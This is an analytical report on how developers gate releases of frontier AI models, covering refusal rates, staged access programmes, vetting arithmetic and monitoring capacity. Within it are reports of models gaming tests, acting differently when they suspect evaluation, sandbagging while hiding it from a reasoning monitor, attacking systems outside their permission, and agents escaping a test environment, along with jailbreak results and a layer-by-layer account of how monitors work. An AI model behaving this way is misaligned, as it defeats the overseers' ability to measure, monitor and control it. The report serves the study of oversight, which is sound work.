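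### The argument for releasing it

OpenAI had to guard against malicious users and against harmful actions that Astra might take on its own. Its layers of protection against malicious users included trained refusals, classifiers, stricter treatment of risky accounts and restricted access to the most advanced cyber abilities. The figure it put forward on 1 September was for trained refusals. Astra refused 91.5% of a fixed set of cyber requests designed to get around refusals, compared with 59% for Sol. The system card also gives results for other subjects.

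| Subject of the attack | GPT-5.6 Sol refused | Astra refused |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber | 59.0% | 91.5% |
| Biology, high risk | 5.8% | 97.3% |
| Biology, severe | 10.3% | 98.2% |
| Violence, moderate | 21.6% | 94.7% |
| Violence, severe | 48.3% | 98.3% |

The comparison with Sol exaggerates the improvement. OpenAI had used automated attackers to write requests that would defeat earlier models, so those models were bound to do badly. Astra's scores are more meaningful, because half of the requests came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used in Astra's training. Astra's refusal rate was lowest in cyber, the only field where OpenAI had placed it in the top tier.

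Astra refused 91.5% of the cyber requests (OpenAI's 95% confidence interval is 88.4% to 94.4%) and failed to refuse 8.5%, or about one in twelve. But real attackers can try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts would be 1 − 0.915¹⁰, or 59%. Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI may suspend an account that keeps trying. The classifiers, which OpenAI had switched off for this test, would also block some of the answers. The refusal rate therefore doesn't show what share of harmful requests would get an answer in the actual product.

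Tests with the other layers switched on come closer to answering that question. OpenAI reports that known cyber jailbreaks no longer produced working attacks on its benchmark. It also searched for new jailbreaks and found some that got the model to help develop attacks. OpenAI put countermeasures in place but does not say how many new jailbreaks it found.

The closest outside figure comes from SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, which tested a version of Astra with safeguards. Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for Sol. The other 17.1% got some kind of answer, though SecureBio has noted that such answers vary in risk. The share of harmless requests that went unanswered also rose, from 1% to 4.7%.

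Four private red-teaming companies tested the cyber safeguards for OpenAI. They could see which layer had blocked each attempt, which gave them an advantage over ordinary attackers, and none found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. This would be strong evidence if readers could tell how hard the companies had tried, but OpenAI does not name them or report how many hours they spent. The outside testers it does name worked on other questions. Irregular examined cyber ability, SecureBio examined biology, and AISI and Apollo Research mainly examined Astra's own conduct.

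OpenAI answered the second danger by pointing to that conduct. In one test, Astra faced extremely hard hacking tasks alongside a decoy, a system it had no permission to attack but that held an easier route to the answer. Sol mounted a substantial attack on the decoy in 55.4% of attempts, and Astra never did. In its *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI also admitted that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol. It released Astra anyway, arguing that Astra was more likely to respect restrictions in the first place.

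AISI's results weaken that argument. In simulated hacking tests where internet access seemed to have been left on by mistake, Astra attacked outside software projects in 60 of 499 runs. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, the number fell to 2 of 500. Clear instructions evidently help a great deal, but many users will not think to give them. On 9 September, six days after the release, OpenAI updated the system card to caution that a lack of observed failures does not show that the model is reliable in other settings.

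### What to assume when the results are unclear

OpenAI acted on 7 August because it could not rule out that the model belonged in the higher tier. Under this approach, a developer treats a model as higher-tier until it can show otherwise. The alternative is to treat the model as lower-tier until someone proves that it meets the higher tier's threshold.

Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 with the stricter safeguards as a precaution, although it had not established that the model needed them. The model was clearly better than its predecessor at some weapons-related tasks, and some outside red-teamers found it qualitatively different from anything they had tested, according to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). Anthropic continued testing and kept the option of removing the safeguards if the model turned out to be below the threshold for them. It did rule out the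 need for the next level of safeguards.

Anthropic chose the stricter safeguards because its policy at the time required them in cases of doubt. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* explains that the company had started preparing the safeguards before it needed them. When it released the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, it judged that the model was below the threshold but expected that one of the next models might reach it. Without that preparation, applying the safeguards as a precaution would have caused a delay.

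Anthropic also observed that the closer a model gets to a threshold, the longer it takes to determine whether the model has crossed it. A developer that waits for proof will therefore wait longest for models near the threshold. In the meantime, it must either hold the model back or sell it with the weaker safeguards.

The choice of default can be put as a comparison of costs. Let *p* be the probability that the model is over the line, *H* the expected harm that the safeguards would prevent if it is, and *C* the cost of the safeguards. Precaution is worthwhile when

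*p* × *H* > *C*

Suppose the safeguards cost $20 million and would prevent $400 million of expected harm if the model is dangerous enough to need them. The developer should then use them if the probability that the model is that dangerous is above 5%. Waiting for near-certainty makes sense only if the safeguards cost almost as much as the harm they prevent. Classifiers are unlikely to cost that much, since Anthropic expected them to add only moderate computing costs, but it is more plausible that a tier requiring a company to stop development would.

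OpenAI used both defaults for Astra. In cyber, doubt was enough to trigger stricter controls. In biology, OpenAI ran four tests for the Critical tier. Astra scored below the warning line on all of them, and OpenAI concluded that it did not need to treat the model as Critical. But it described the lines as preliminary and said that three of them were difficult to set. On the test where Astra came closest, it scored 0.53 against a line of 0.60, almost the same as Sol's score. OpenAI's conclusion is reasonable given these scores, but if the lines are too high, a model could cross the real threshold without triggering a warning.

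### How the evidence wears out

A benchmark loses its value once every new model does well on it. OpenAI has retired two of its tests for High cyber ability for this reason, and it may retire two of its four tests for High biological ability. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had saturated AISI's cyber tests. In 6 of 10 attempts, Mythos Preview completed an AISI simulation of a 32-step attack on a company network, which would take human experts about 20 hours.

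AISI estimated in November 2025 that cyber ability was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months, and the two models exceeded that faster trend. A test that can measure three more doublings would stay useful for two years at the first rate and about 14 months at the second.

Laboratory trials are harder for models to outgrow, but they take so long that, as Anthropic found, stronger models are available by the time they finish. The 27 days between Astra's first warning and its release was too short for a trial lasting months. A late positive result is still useful, because a stronger successor will probably help people at least as much. But a developer that wants to release a model needs a negative result, and a late one is weak evidence about the successor.

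Models can also score well on a test without having the ability it measures. OpenAI retired a protein test after some early versions of its models worked out the number of correct answers from a variable's name. Another model tried to get into AISI's testing infrastructure during a cyber test that AISI had accidentally made impossible to solve. AISI treats its counts of such cheating as minimums because its detector may miss cases.

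### Models that suspect a test

A better-designed benchmark can fix some of these problems, but it is harder to stop a model from noticing that it is being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. An alignment evaluation checks whether a model behaves as its developer intends. Even if the model behaves well in such a test, the testers have very few cases in which it did so without suspecting a test.

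Experiments suggest that models behave differently when they suspect they are being tested. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reported that covert harmful behaviour increased when researchers removed a model's awareness of being tested and decreased when they added it. Some of the good conduct in tests therefore depends on that awareness.

Testers usually detect a model's suspicion that it is being tested by reading the reasoning it writes before it acts, and this probably misses a lot. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* describes AISI's tests of Claude Opus 4.6, in which the model could correctly identify evaluations 80% of the time but mentioned being evaluated in only 2.3% of interactions. Models also need to write down less than they used to. Without any written working, Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, according to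 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's findings. For earlier models, the limit was problems that would take a student about 6 minutes.

This weakens OpenAI's case for Astra in particular, because the company relied so heavily on the model's good behavior. Apollo Research tested Astra for deception over three days and found that it voiced awareness of being tested in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on how long it reasoned. OpenAI reports that Apollo did not consider the low rates of misconduct it saw to be substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment.

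A model that suspects it is being tested can also look worse than it is. In AISI's simulated hacking tests, Astra often considered that its environment might be fake, and sometimes correctly identified flaws in the simulation. If it attacked only because it knew that no real project was at risk, the 60 attacks are less alarming. But AISI notes that other companies' models had wrongly described parts of their environment as simulated before attacking real systems. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI similarly disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test made newer models behave better than Claude Mythos 5, which had targeted a real software developer during an AISI test.

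Capability tests have a related vulnerability, since a model could deliberately do badly. When OpenAI instructed Astra to underperform on a test of dangerous knowledge, its score fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. A warning threshold between those scores would have failed to flag the model. When OpenAI also told Astra to hide its underperformance, a monitor that read its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate mistakes, compared with nearly all of Sol's. Because Astra was following instructions, the experiment shows that it can do this, but not that it is inclined to. Still, OpenAI concluded that if the model did try this covertly, the company would "likely be unable to catch it reliably".

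Tests of classifiers are less exposed to the problem, because a separate classifier can block a dangerous answer whether or not the main model suspects a test. The most promising remedy for tests of the model's own conduct is to make them resemble ordinary work. OpenAI took 54,218 tasks that its employees had given to its coding agents and had Astra and Sol each redo the final step with simulated tools. Astra received 34 flags for serious misconduct and Sol received 73. The gap remained when OpenAI excluded cases in which either model had voiced suspicion. The simulation was fairly realistic. When a judge had to pick the real record from a pair, it chose Astra's simulated one 42.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if it could not tell them apart. Astra still voiced suspicion in 9.6% of the tasks, against 2.8% for Sol. OpenAI also cautions that work inside the company differs from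 what customers do, so the result is a better guide to internal use than to the release that the gate is supposed to control.

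## Admitting users in stages

After testing, a developer is still unsure how a model will behave with customers and how hard people will try to misuse it. Admitting users in stages limits the damage if the developer has misjudged the risk, and it produces evidence that pre-release tests can't. In cybersecurity, giving defenders access first also lets them repair flaws in their software before attackers have an equally good tool.

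### The usual stages

The most capable models of 2026 went through several of the stages below. The last column lists what a developer should find out before moving to the next stage.

| Stage | Whom the developer checks | What it relaxes | What it should know before the next stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal deployment | Its own staff | Often most of the safeguards | Which dangerous abilities the model has, and whether it stays within its permissions |
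| A few outside testers | Each tester | Whatever the test requires | How much time and skill it takes to break the safeguards |
| Vetted organisations | The organisation, its purpose and its security | Classifiers that would block its ordinary work | Whether outsiders get in, whether members misuse the model, and whether the safeguards meant for the public hold |
| General release with some functions held back | Only users who apply for those functions | Nothing for ordinary users | Whether the safeguards can tell harmful requests from harmless ones, and whether monitoring can keep up |
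| General release of every function behind safeguards | Hardly anyone | Nothing | No further stage |

Things can go wrong in the first two stages without a malicious user. *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* (Stan, 2026) reported that Anthropic's models had reached the open internet during four cybersecurity evaluations, all built by the same outside partner. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had switched off its production safeguards for that test and believes they would have prevented the attack, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*.

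In a general release, a developer can either hold a function back, so that even honest customers must apply to use it, or leave it in place and rely on safeguards alone to try to block only the harmful requests. The second approach is difficult in cybersecurity because defenders and attackers both ask models to find flaws. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) explains that the company's generally available models therefore "block most cyber work". OpenAI similarly kept Astra's most advanced cyber features for a small group of testers and acknowledged that this would prevent some legitimate defensive work.

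### How many users vetting can cover

Suppose that one person in every 10,000 with access to a model would misuse it. A developer admits 50 organisations, each of which lets 20 employees use the model, so there are 1,000 users. The chance that at least one of them is a misuser is

1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 10%

With 120 such organisations there are 2,400 users, and the chance of at least one misuser is about 21%. With a million users, the developer should expect about 100 misusers and is practically certain to have at least one.

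If vetting users' identity and purpose keeps out nine misusers in ten, the chance of a misuser among the 50 organisations falls to about 1%. The same checks on a million people would still let in about ten misusers. To reduce the expected number to 0.1, the figure for the original 1,000 users without vetting, the checks would have to keep out 999 misusers in every 1,000. No developer could examine a million customers that closely. Vetting can therefore be the main protection for a small release, but a wide release depends on safeguards that stop most of the misusers who get in and on monitoring that catches others.

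The rate of one in 10,000 is invented. The true rate could be higher, since people who want to misuse a model have an extra reason to apply, although most would probably lack the skill to do much damage. The calculation also counts only people the developer has admitted. Anthropic's experience with its Claude Mythos models shows why that is too narrow.

### Claude Mythos

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes the model as able to outdo all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company had no plans for a general release and instead gave access to 11 named partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, with up to $100 million in usage credits. It also planned to test new safeguards on a less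 dangerous model. This was sensible because vetted partners have little reason to attack the safeguards, so their experience reveals little about how well the safeguards would withstand the public.

Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people from a private online forum had been using Mythos regularly for two weeks, starting on the first day, 7 April. They had not used it for cybersecurity, according to Arab News' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026). Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through an outside vendor's environment. It also said it had no evidence of any effect on its own systems, according to Tech Brew (2026), whose headline pointed out that the group had Mythos before CISA, the US government's civilian cyber defence agency. Bloomberg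 relied on one unnamed person and on documents it had seen, so the details are uncertain.

Each additional organisation brings more accounts and contractors that could let outsiders in. If each organisation had a 1% chance of such a leak in a year, again an invented number, the chance of at least one leak would be about 40% with 50 organisations and 87% with 200. Checking that applicants are honest doesn't reduce this risk, so a developer also has to check their security.

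Soon after the leak became public, the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to admit about 70 more organisations, for a total of about 120. Hindustan Times' *White House Opposes Anthropic’s Plan to Expand Access to Mythos Model* reported that officials objected on security grounds. Some also worried that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve so many organisations without hampering the government's own use of Mythos. The security objection was reasonable so soon after a leak, but the worry about computing power was about priority access to a scarce service, not misuse.

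On 2 June Anthropic went further than the plan the White House had opposed. Its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that the programme was expanding to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, bringing the total to about 200. The new members worked in fields such as power, water and healthcare, and reportedly included NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) reported that Anthropic declined to name them.

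If 200 organisations had 20 users each and the misuse rate stayed the same, the chance of including at least one misuser would be 33%. Each new organisation had to meet Anthropic's security requirements, but the announcement did not describe them. The announcement mentioned several weeks of work with the US government but not the earlier objection, so outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic had resolved the security concerns or the government had dropped them.

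In the same announcement, Anthropic said that a general release of Mythos-level abilities would need highly robust safeguards, which it believed no developer had yet built. One week later, it released Claude Fable 5 to the public. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Launches Mythos-Class Models After Developing Safeguards* reported that Fable 5 was the same underlying model as the new Claude Mythos 5, but passed questions on cybersecurity and some other topics to a weaker model. The two announcements are compatible because Anthropic, which had not found a precise way to separate attackers from defenders, withheld most cyber help from both.

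After a government order briefly suspended both models in June, Anthropic found a way to serve more defenders without giving them direct access. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced in August that business customers could have Mythos 5 scan their code through a product called Claude Security. Customers receive a list of flaws and suggested repairs, but they can't ask Mythos to write an attack. Anthropic reasons that the riskiest behaviour occurs when users can steer the model themselves. A list of flaws could still help someone who scans code they don't own, since much software is open for anyone to copy. Anthropic says the product is only for code the customer owns, and the protection depends partly on how well Anthropic enforces that limit.

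### Tiers for vetted users

In October 2026 Anthropic merged Project Glasswing with its Cyber Verification Program, which had let security teams use its less capable models with fewer restrictions. The merged programme has three tiers. OpenAI had already divided Daybreak, its programme for cyber defenders, into two tiers. Google's equivalent, Fairwind, opened in September with a single level of access.

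| Tier | Who can get it | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Defense | Security teams, infrastructure operators, open-source maintainers, and individual researchers with a record of reporting flaws | Investigating incidents, analysing malware and confirming flaws |
| Anthropic Red Team | Organisations only | Also simulated attacks on systems they may test, but not deploying ransomware or testing high-risk safety systems |
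| Anthropic Specialized | A few organisations, each reviewed with the US government | Also tests of power grids, flight systems and similar targets |
| OpenAI Daybreak Blue | Approved individuals and organisations | General models without the usual screening of cyber requests |
| OpenAI Daybreak Red | Approved individuals and organisations doing advanced security work | Models trained to refuse fewer cyber requests |
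| Google Fairwind | Governments, infrastructure operators and other trusted partners | A specialised model that finds and repairs flaws |

Anthropic tested its tiers before it enlarged the programme. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) describes ten challenges in which Claude Opus 5.5 had to plan and carry out a multi-stage cyber operation. Anthropic ran each challenge five times under each tier's safeguards. Without vetted access, the safeguards blocked all 50 trials at the first prompt. With Defense Access, they blocked 46 at some point, and the model completed the other four. With Red Team Access, they blocked none, and the model completed 34.

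Anthropic concluded that it could safely share advanced cyber skills with more defenders, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026). The results support this reasonably well for the Defense tier, where the safeguards would usually obstruct a dishonest member. However, four of 50 attempts (8%) succeeded, and a member can try more than once.

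The results are no evidence that the Red Team tier is safe. The model completed 68% of the trials in that tier and 67.6% with no safeguards, so the only real protection against someone using the tier for this kind of attack is vetting and monitoring, which the test did not measure. It would be more useful to know how many members Anthropic has expelled for misuse and how long it took to notice them.

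It matters little that Anthropic tested Opus instead of Mythos. On the same benchmark, Mythos 5.1 scored 61.7%, slightly less than Opus 5.5 without safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. The newer Mythos 5.2, which vetted organisations can now use, scored 76.3%. By default, Anthropic keeps Mythos users' data for 30 days to look for misuse. Eligible members that already had a zero-data-retention agreement can keep it until a system that monitors data on the customer's own infrastructure is ready. Anthropic therefore has less data to examine if one of those members comes under suspicion.

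OpenAI's tiers differ more in what they allow. Daybreak Blue removes the screening around GPT-5.6 Sol but leaves Sol's trained refusals, while Daybreak Red gives access to GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version of Sol that OpenAI trained to refuse less often. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) compares the tiers on advanced requests, such as requests for ways to get around a login. Sol completed 1.5% of them for ordinary users and 2.0% with Blue access, while GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0%. Sol's trained refusals evidently block almost all of these requests even without the screening, so a stolen Blue account would be far less useful to an attacker than a stolen Red one.

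But another of OpenAI's results suggests that Blue access is more powerful than the 2.0% implies. On ExploitBench, the benchmark of flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, Sol with Blue access did better than GPT-5.6-Cyber under the standard conditions. Sol can therefore write serious exploits and, at least on a benchmark, doesn't refuse to. How much Blue access restricts Sol may depend on how a user presents the task.

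OpenAI verifies members' identities, monitors their use and requires legal statements about their work. Since 1 September 2026 it has also required individual members to use hardware security keys, physical devices that make a stolen password much less useful. The keys address leaked accounts more directly than any check on an applicant's intentions.

More people can benefit from a model's abilities than the number of members suggests. TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* reported that Daybreak partners can build the models into their own products for clients. OpenAI then depends on each partner to limit what those clients can do.

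### Google's two-week stages

Google's programme is the largest of the three by published membership, with more than 650 partners at its launch on 2 September 2026 (Flynn, 2026, *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises*). Partners must give access only to their internal cybersecurity, incident response or penetration testing teams and use protections such as multi-factor authentication. If each partner had 20 users, the chance of at least one misuser in the programme would be about 73% at the rate assumed earlier. At this size, a developer should plan for misuse even among vetted users.

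Google's limited releases of its Gemini 4 models were much shorter than Anthropic's. On 30 September, Google gave Gemini 4 Argon only to a vetted group of cybersecurity experts (Arab News, *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*). Paying subscribers could use Argon in Google Search from 13 October (The Free Press Journal, *Google Brings Gemini 4 Carbon To AI Mode In Search*). Google first offered the stronger Gemini 4 Carbon to selected defenders on 28 October and widened access about two weeks later. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public nine weeks after announcing Mythos Preview.

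A short stage can still be careful. Google also gave the US government early access to Argon, and two weeks may be enough for testers to find obvious failures and for engineers to adjust a classifier. But it's too short to give defenders much of a head start. Anthropic reports that verifying flaws, telling the software's maintainers and installing repairs now take longer than finding the flaws.

### Deciding when to admit more

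None of the three announcements gives a measurable criterion for admitting more users. Google planned to open Argon to more people once it was convinced that the model was sufficiently robust, according to *Google pulls back the curtain to tease Gemini 4 Argon* (Schenck, 2026). For Carbon, it tied wider access to its evaluation of the protections against misuse, according to *Google lansează Gemini 4 Carbon* (Mediafax). Anthropic had made broader access to Mythos-class models depend on its ability to build sufficient safeguards, according to *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (Axios, 2026). All three conditions are sensible, but an outsider could not use any of them to show that a company had widened access too early.

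A developer could set a criterion for each purpose of a stage. To test its access controls, it might require 60 days without an unexplained login before doubling the number of organisations with access. The Mythos release would not have met that condition in April, if Anthropic had noticed the intruders. To give defenders a head start, a developer might wait to admit more users until software makers have repaired 90% of the critical flaws found in the current stage.

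The published figures on Glasswing mostly count flaws found, which does not show how much safer the software has become. Partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July 2026, and Anthropic's scans of open-source software found another 5,500 by October. Of all these flaws, more than 33,000 were critical or high severity. The partners' total is probably too low because it comes from a survey of only some partners.

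A rule based on repairs could also delay a release indefinitely, because the partners keep finding new flaws. A long delay could outlast the head start, which ends when somebody else releases a similar model. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards. A developer could therefore combine the repair target with a deadline for reviewing the decision, and publish both before the stage begins.

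### Defenders left outside

Vetted access gives a few companies power over who can defend themselves. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. Most of the named launch partners were very large companies. Engadget's *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model* lists Accenture, IBM, CrowdStrike and Cisco among those joining Daybreak. A security firm with access can offer its customers something that a smaller competitor without it can't. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that defenders who rely on the public models have complained of high refusal rates.

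Anthropic estimates that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers will probably need the most advanced cyber tools. Glasswing had 200 organisations in June, or one in a thousand if the total is 200,000. Three security organisations warned in a joint report cited by CyberScoop that organisations were "likely to be overwhelmed" in the near term, because attackers with AI could exploit flaws faster than defenders could repair them.

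Anthropic replies that it chose members whose software many others depend on. For most of them, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. When such a company repairs a flaw, everyone who installs the update benefits, including small firms that never applied to join. This is a good argument for starting with the makers of operating systems and browsers. But starting with them doesn't help a clinic that uses a booking system a local contractor wrote, or a water company that can't install an update without shutting down its pumps.

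The developers have since made it easier for small defenders to get help. Anthropic lets independent researchers, open-source maintainers and bug hunters apply for Defense Access, and it aims to answer them within a few days. Individuals can't get its Red Team tier, though, so a freelance tester is worse off than a consultancy. OpenAI accepts approved individuals in both of its tiers and describes its aim as "democratizing access to frontier intelligence for defenders". Google lets any cloud customer use its repair tool with publicly available models.

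Some small defenders need staff more than access. In October, Anthropic (2026) introduced free, regular scans for open-source projects and a programme that sends engineers to help protect critical infrastructure. It had already set aside $35 million in credits for open-source security. These programmes answer the objection better than a shorter application form would, but they are too recent to have much of a record. Anthropic acknowledged at their launch that it had not "yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk".

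### Caution or a shortage of computing power

Another objection is that Anthropic limited Mythos because it couldn't serve more users. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advised the White House on AI, was among those who speculated that a shortage of computing power was one reason for the small release. The White House's concern about capacity made this plausible, and the additional computing power from Anthropic's recent deals with Amazon, Google and Broadcom would take time to arrive.

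Anthropic said it limited access because it lacked adequate safeguards, and its later conduct mostly fits that explanation. A company short of computing power would probably limit how much everyone uses a model, whatever the purpose. With Fable 5, Anthropic opened the model to the public but withheld help on particular dangerous subjects. It has kept the distinction since then, even though Mythos 5.2 starts at $8 per million tokens (small pieces of text) of input, down from $25 for Mythos Preview.

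This evidence is weaker for April than for June. Anthropic may have had both reasons at first and found more capacity by the time it released Fable 5. Prices also reflect competition and efficiency, not just supply. Outsiders could judge the April decision better if Anthropic published how much capacity it had then and how many qualified applicants it turned away. Anthropic's reason matters for the gate because a limit imposed only for lack of computing power will disappear when the new data centres open, whether or not the safeguards are ready.

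## Working out how much monitoring a release needs

A developer relies on monitoring to detect harmful things the model does by itself and, when a release is too large for vetting to keep out every misuser, to detect the ones who get in. How much monitoring it needs depends on how many people use the model, how often the automated detectors are wrong, how long a person takes to check a case, and how soon somebody has to act. A developer can measure most of this while the first groups are using the model and then, before letting the next group in, work out whether it could monitor them adequately.

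### From a flag to an action

Monitoring usually starts with an automated detector that checks every exchange (a user's message and the model's answer) and flags those that might be dangerous. The detector has to use little compute because it runs on every exchange. A more thorough automated reviewer, often another language model, examines the flagged exchanges in context and discards most of them. A person reads the rest and decides how to respond, for example by pausing the conversation, suspending the account or telling the police. The Frontier Model Forum describes interventions that are proportionate to the concern, so a doubtful case might only lead to closer checks on an account.

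A detector's sensitivity is the share of dangerous exchanges that it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of harmless exchanges that it flags. Its precision is the share of flagged exchanges that are dangerous. A detector can have high sensitivity and a tiny false positive rate but still have very low precision, because harmless exchanges are far more common than dangerous ones.

### A worked example with a million users

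The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a model has one million users who each have 50 exchanges a week, and the detector flags 0.1% of harmless exchanges. Nearly all of the 50 million exchanges are harmless, so the number of false flags is

50,000,000 × 0.001 = 50,000 a week

At five minutes each, these flags take about 4,167 hours to read. If a reviewer can spend 30 hours a week on them, the company needs about 139 reviewers (4,167 ÷ 30).

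Now suppose that one exchange in a million is dangerous and that the detector catches 90% of those. It then flags 45 of the 50 dangerous exchanges each week. Its precision is 45 ÷ 50,045, or 0.09%, so fewer than one flag in 1,000 is real. Each reviewer reads 360 flags a week and sees a real one about once every three weeks. Reviewers would find it hard to stay attentive, and a tired one could easily dismiss a real flag.

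A second automated stage makes the work manageable. Suppose it discards 99% of the false flags and keeps 95% of the true ones.

| | Detector only | Detector and second stage |
|---|---|---|
| False flags a week | 50,000 | 500 |
| True flags a week | 45 | 43 |
| Precision | 0.09% | 7.9% |
| Reviewers needed | 139 | 1.5 |
| Dangerous exchanges caught | 90% | 85.5% |

The second stage misses about two additional dangerous exchanges a week but saves the work of 137 people. It also makes the remaining work easier to do well, because about one flag in 13 is now real.

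The last row is the product of 0.90 and 0.95, and it still leaves out several ways to lose a case. A fuller version is

share stopped = coverage × detector's sensitivity × share kept by automated review × share that people recognise × share they act on

If the system covers 90% of the traffic and staff recognise 90% of the real cases, the total falls from 85.5% to 69%, even if they act on every case they recognise. If any one factor is zero, the system stops nothing.

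The calculation counts individual exchanges, but catching a person who makes many dangerous requests can be easier than catching any one exchange. If someone needs 30 dangerous answers and the system catches only 11% of dangerous exchanges, the chance of catching at least one of the 30 is 1 − 0.89³⁰, or about 97%, provided that the chances are independent. They usually aren't, because a trick that gets one request past a detector will often work for the next one too. An agent, a model that carries out long tasks with software tools, might also do serious damage in a single session.

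### Ten times as many users

Suppose the company now opens the model to ten million people and all the rates stay the same. After both automated stages, about 5,430 flags a week remain, and reading them takes 452 hours. The company can hire more reviewers, raise the threshold for flagging, or leave some flags unread.

| Choice | Reviewers | Flags read a week | Dangerous exchanges caught, out of 500 |
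|---|---|---|---|
| Hire more staff | 16 | 5,428 | 428 |
| Raise the bar | 2 | 680 | 180 |
| Leave flags unread | 2 | 720 | 57 |

For the higher bar, the table assumes a stricter second stage discards 99.9% of false flags but keeps only 40% of true ones. For the unread flags, it assumes the two reviewers pick flags at random. In practice they would probably start with the most suspicious ones, which would have much the same effect as raising the bar.

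Hiring 14 people takes months and money, while raising the bar for flagging takes only a settings change. Outsiders would have trouble telling which the company had chosen, because after raising the bar it could still truthfully report that its staff read every flag, even though total detection had fallen from 85.5% to 36%.

A better detector would reduce the work without this loss. The company could also limit how many people it admits, using the same arithmetic. If it plans to keep reviewers busy for 80% of their 30 hours, each can read 288 flags a week, enough for about 530,000 users. A gate could require one reviewer for every 530,000 users before an expansion. The company would have to recalculate this figure at each stage, because the next group may behave differently. Vetted security researchers often set off cyber detectors for legitimate reasons, while the general public includes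 more people who are trying to evade them.

### Why a full workload causes delay

The company should leave some slack because flags don't arrive evenly. When several come in at once, they wait, and a reviewer who is almost fully occupied has little time to catch up. For a simple queue with one reviewer, the average time from a flag to the end of its review is

review time ÷ (1 − load)

where load is the share of working time that the flags take up. With five-minute reviews, the average is 5 review times, or 25 minutes, at 80% load. At 95% load it is 20 review times, or 100 minutes. A manager who looked only at the payroll might see the move from 80% to 95% as a modest gain in efficiency, but it makes the delay four times as long. The formula assumes that flags arrive at random and that review times vary a good deal. A team sharing one queue does better at the same load, though its delays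 also rise steeply as it gets close to 100%.

For a small team, the time of day matters even more. The two reviewers in the first example cover at most 60 of the 168 hours in a week, so a flag on Friday night might wait until Monday. Keeping one person on duty at all times takes six reviewers (168 ÷ 30 = 5.6), even though there are only 45 hours of flags to read each week. The person on duty would be busy 27% of the time, and the average flag would take about seven minutes to handle. Two reviewers are enough if the purpose is to ban misusers eventually, but stopping an attack in progress takes six.

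### OpenAI's system and its cost

In August 2026, a few weeks after its test agents had broken into Hugging Face, OpenAI published figures on the computing power its monitoring uses. Its detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every token the model produces and pass anything suspicious to increasingly powerful automated investigators. OpenAI estimates that this takes about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors. OpenAI says the proportion varies substantially between training and testing workloads, so the estimate is only a rough guide to what monitoring a public release would need.

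The company also aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after the system detects concerning activity. If the alert is about a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have another 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, and otherwise they are expected to pause the activity. Even if everyone meets these targets, the activity can continue for an hour after it is first detected. But the default is sensible, because an overloaded team that follows the rule will pause some harmless work rather than let dangerous work continue.

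Expanding the monitoring also delayed OpenAI's research. The company paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, partly to extend the system's coverage. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reported that OpenAI's largest planned training run was still on hold afterwards.

By October the system had four automated layers, which OpenAI set out in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026).

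| Layer | What it does |
|---|---|
| Activation probes | Look for worrying patterns in the model's internal activity, and tolerate many false alarms |
| Reviewer model | Reads the recent conversation, the model's reasoning and its use of tools |
| Investigating agent | Reconstructs the whole case and can run code in an isolated environment |
| Automated investigation | For sensitive work, compares the case with network logs and other records, then decides whether to alert a person |

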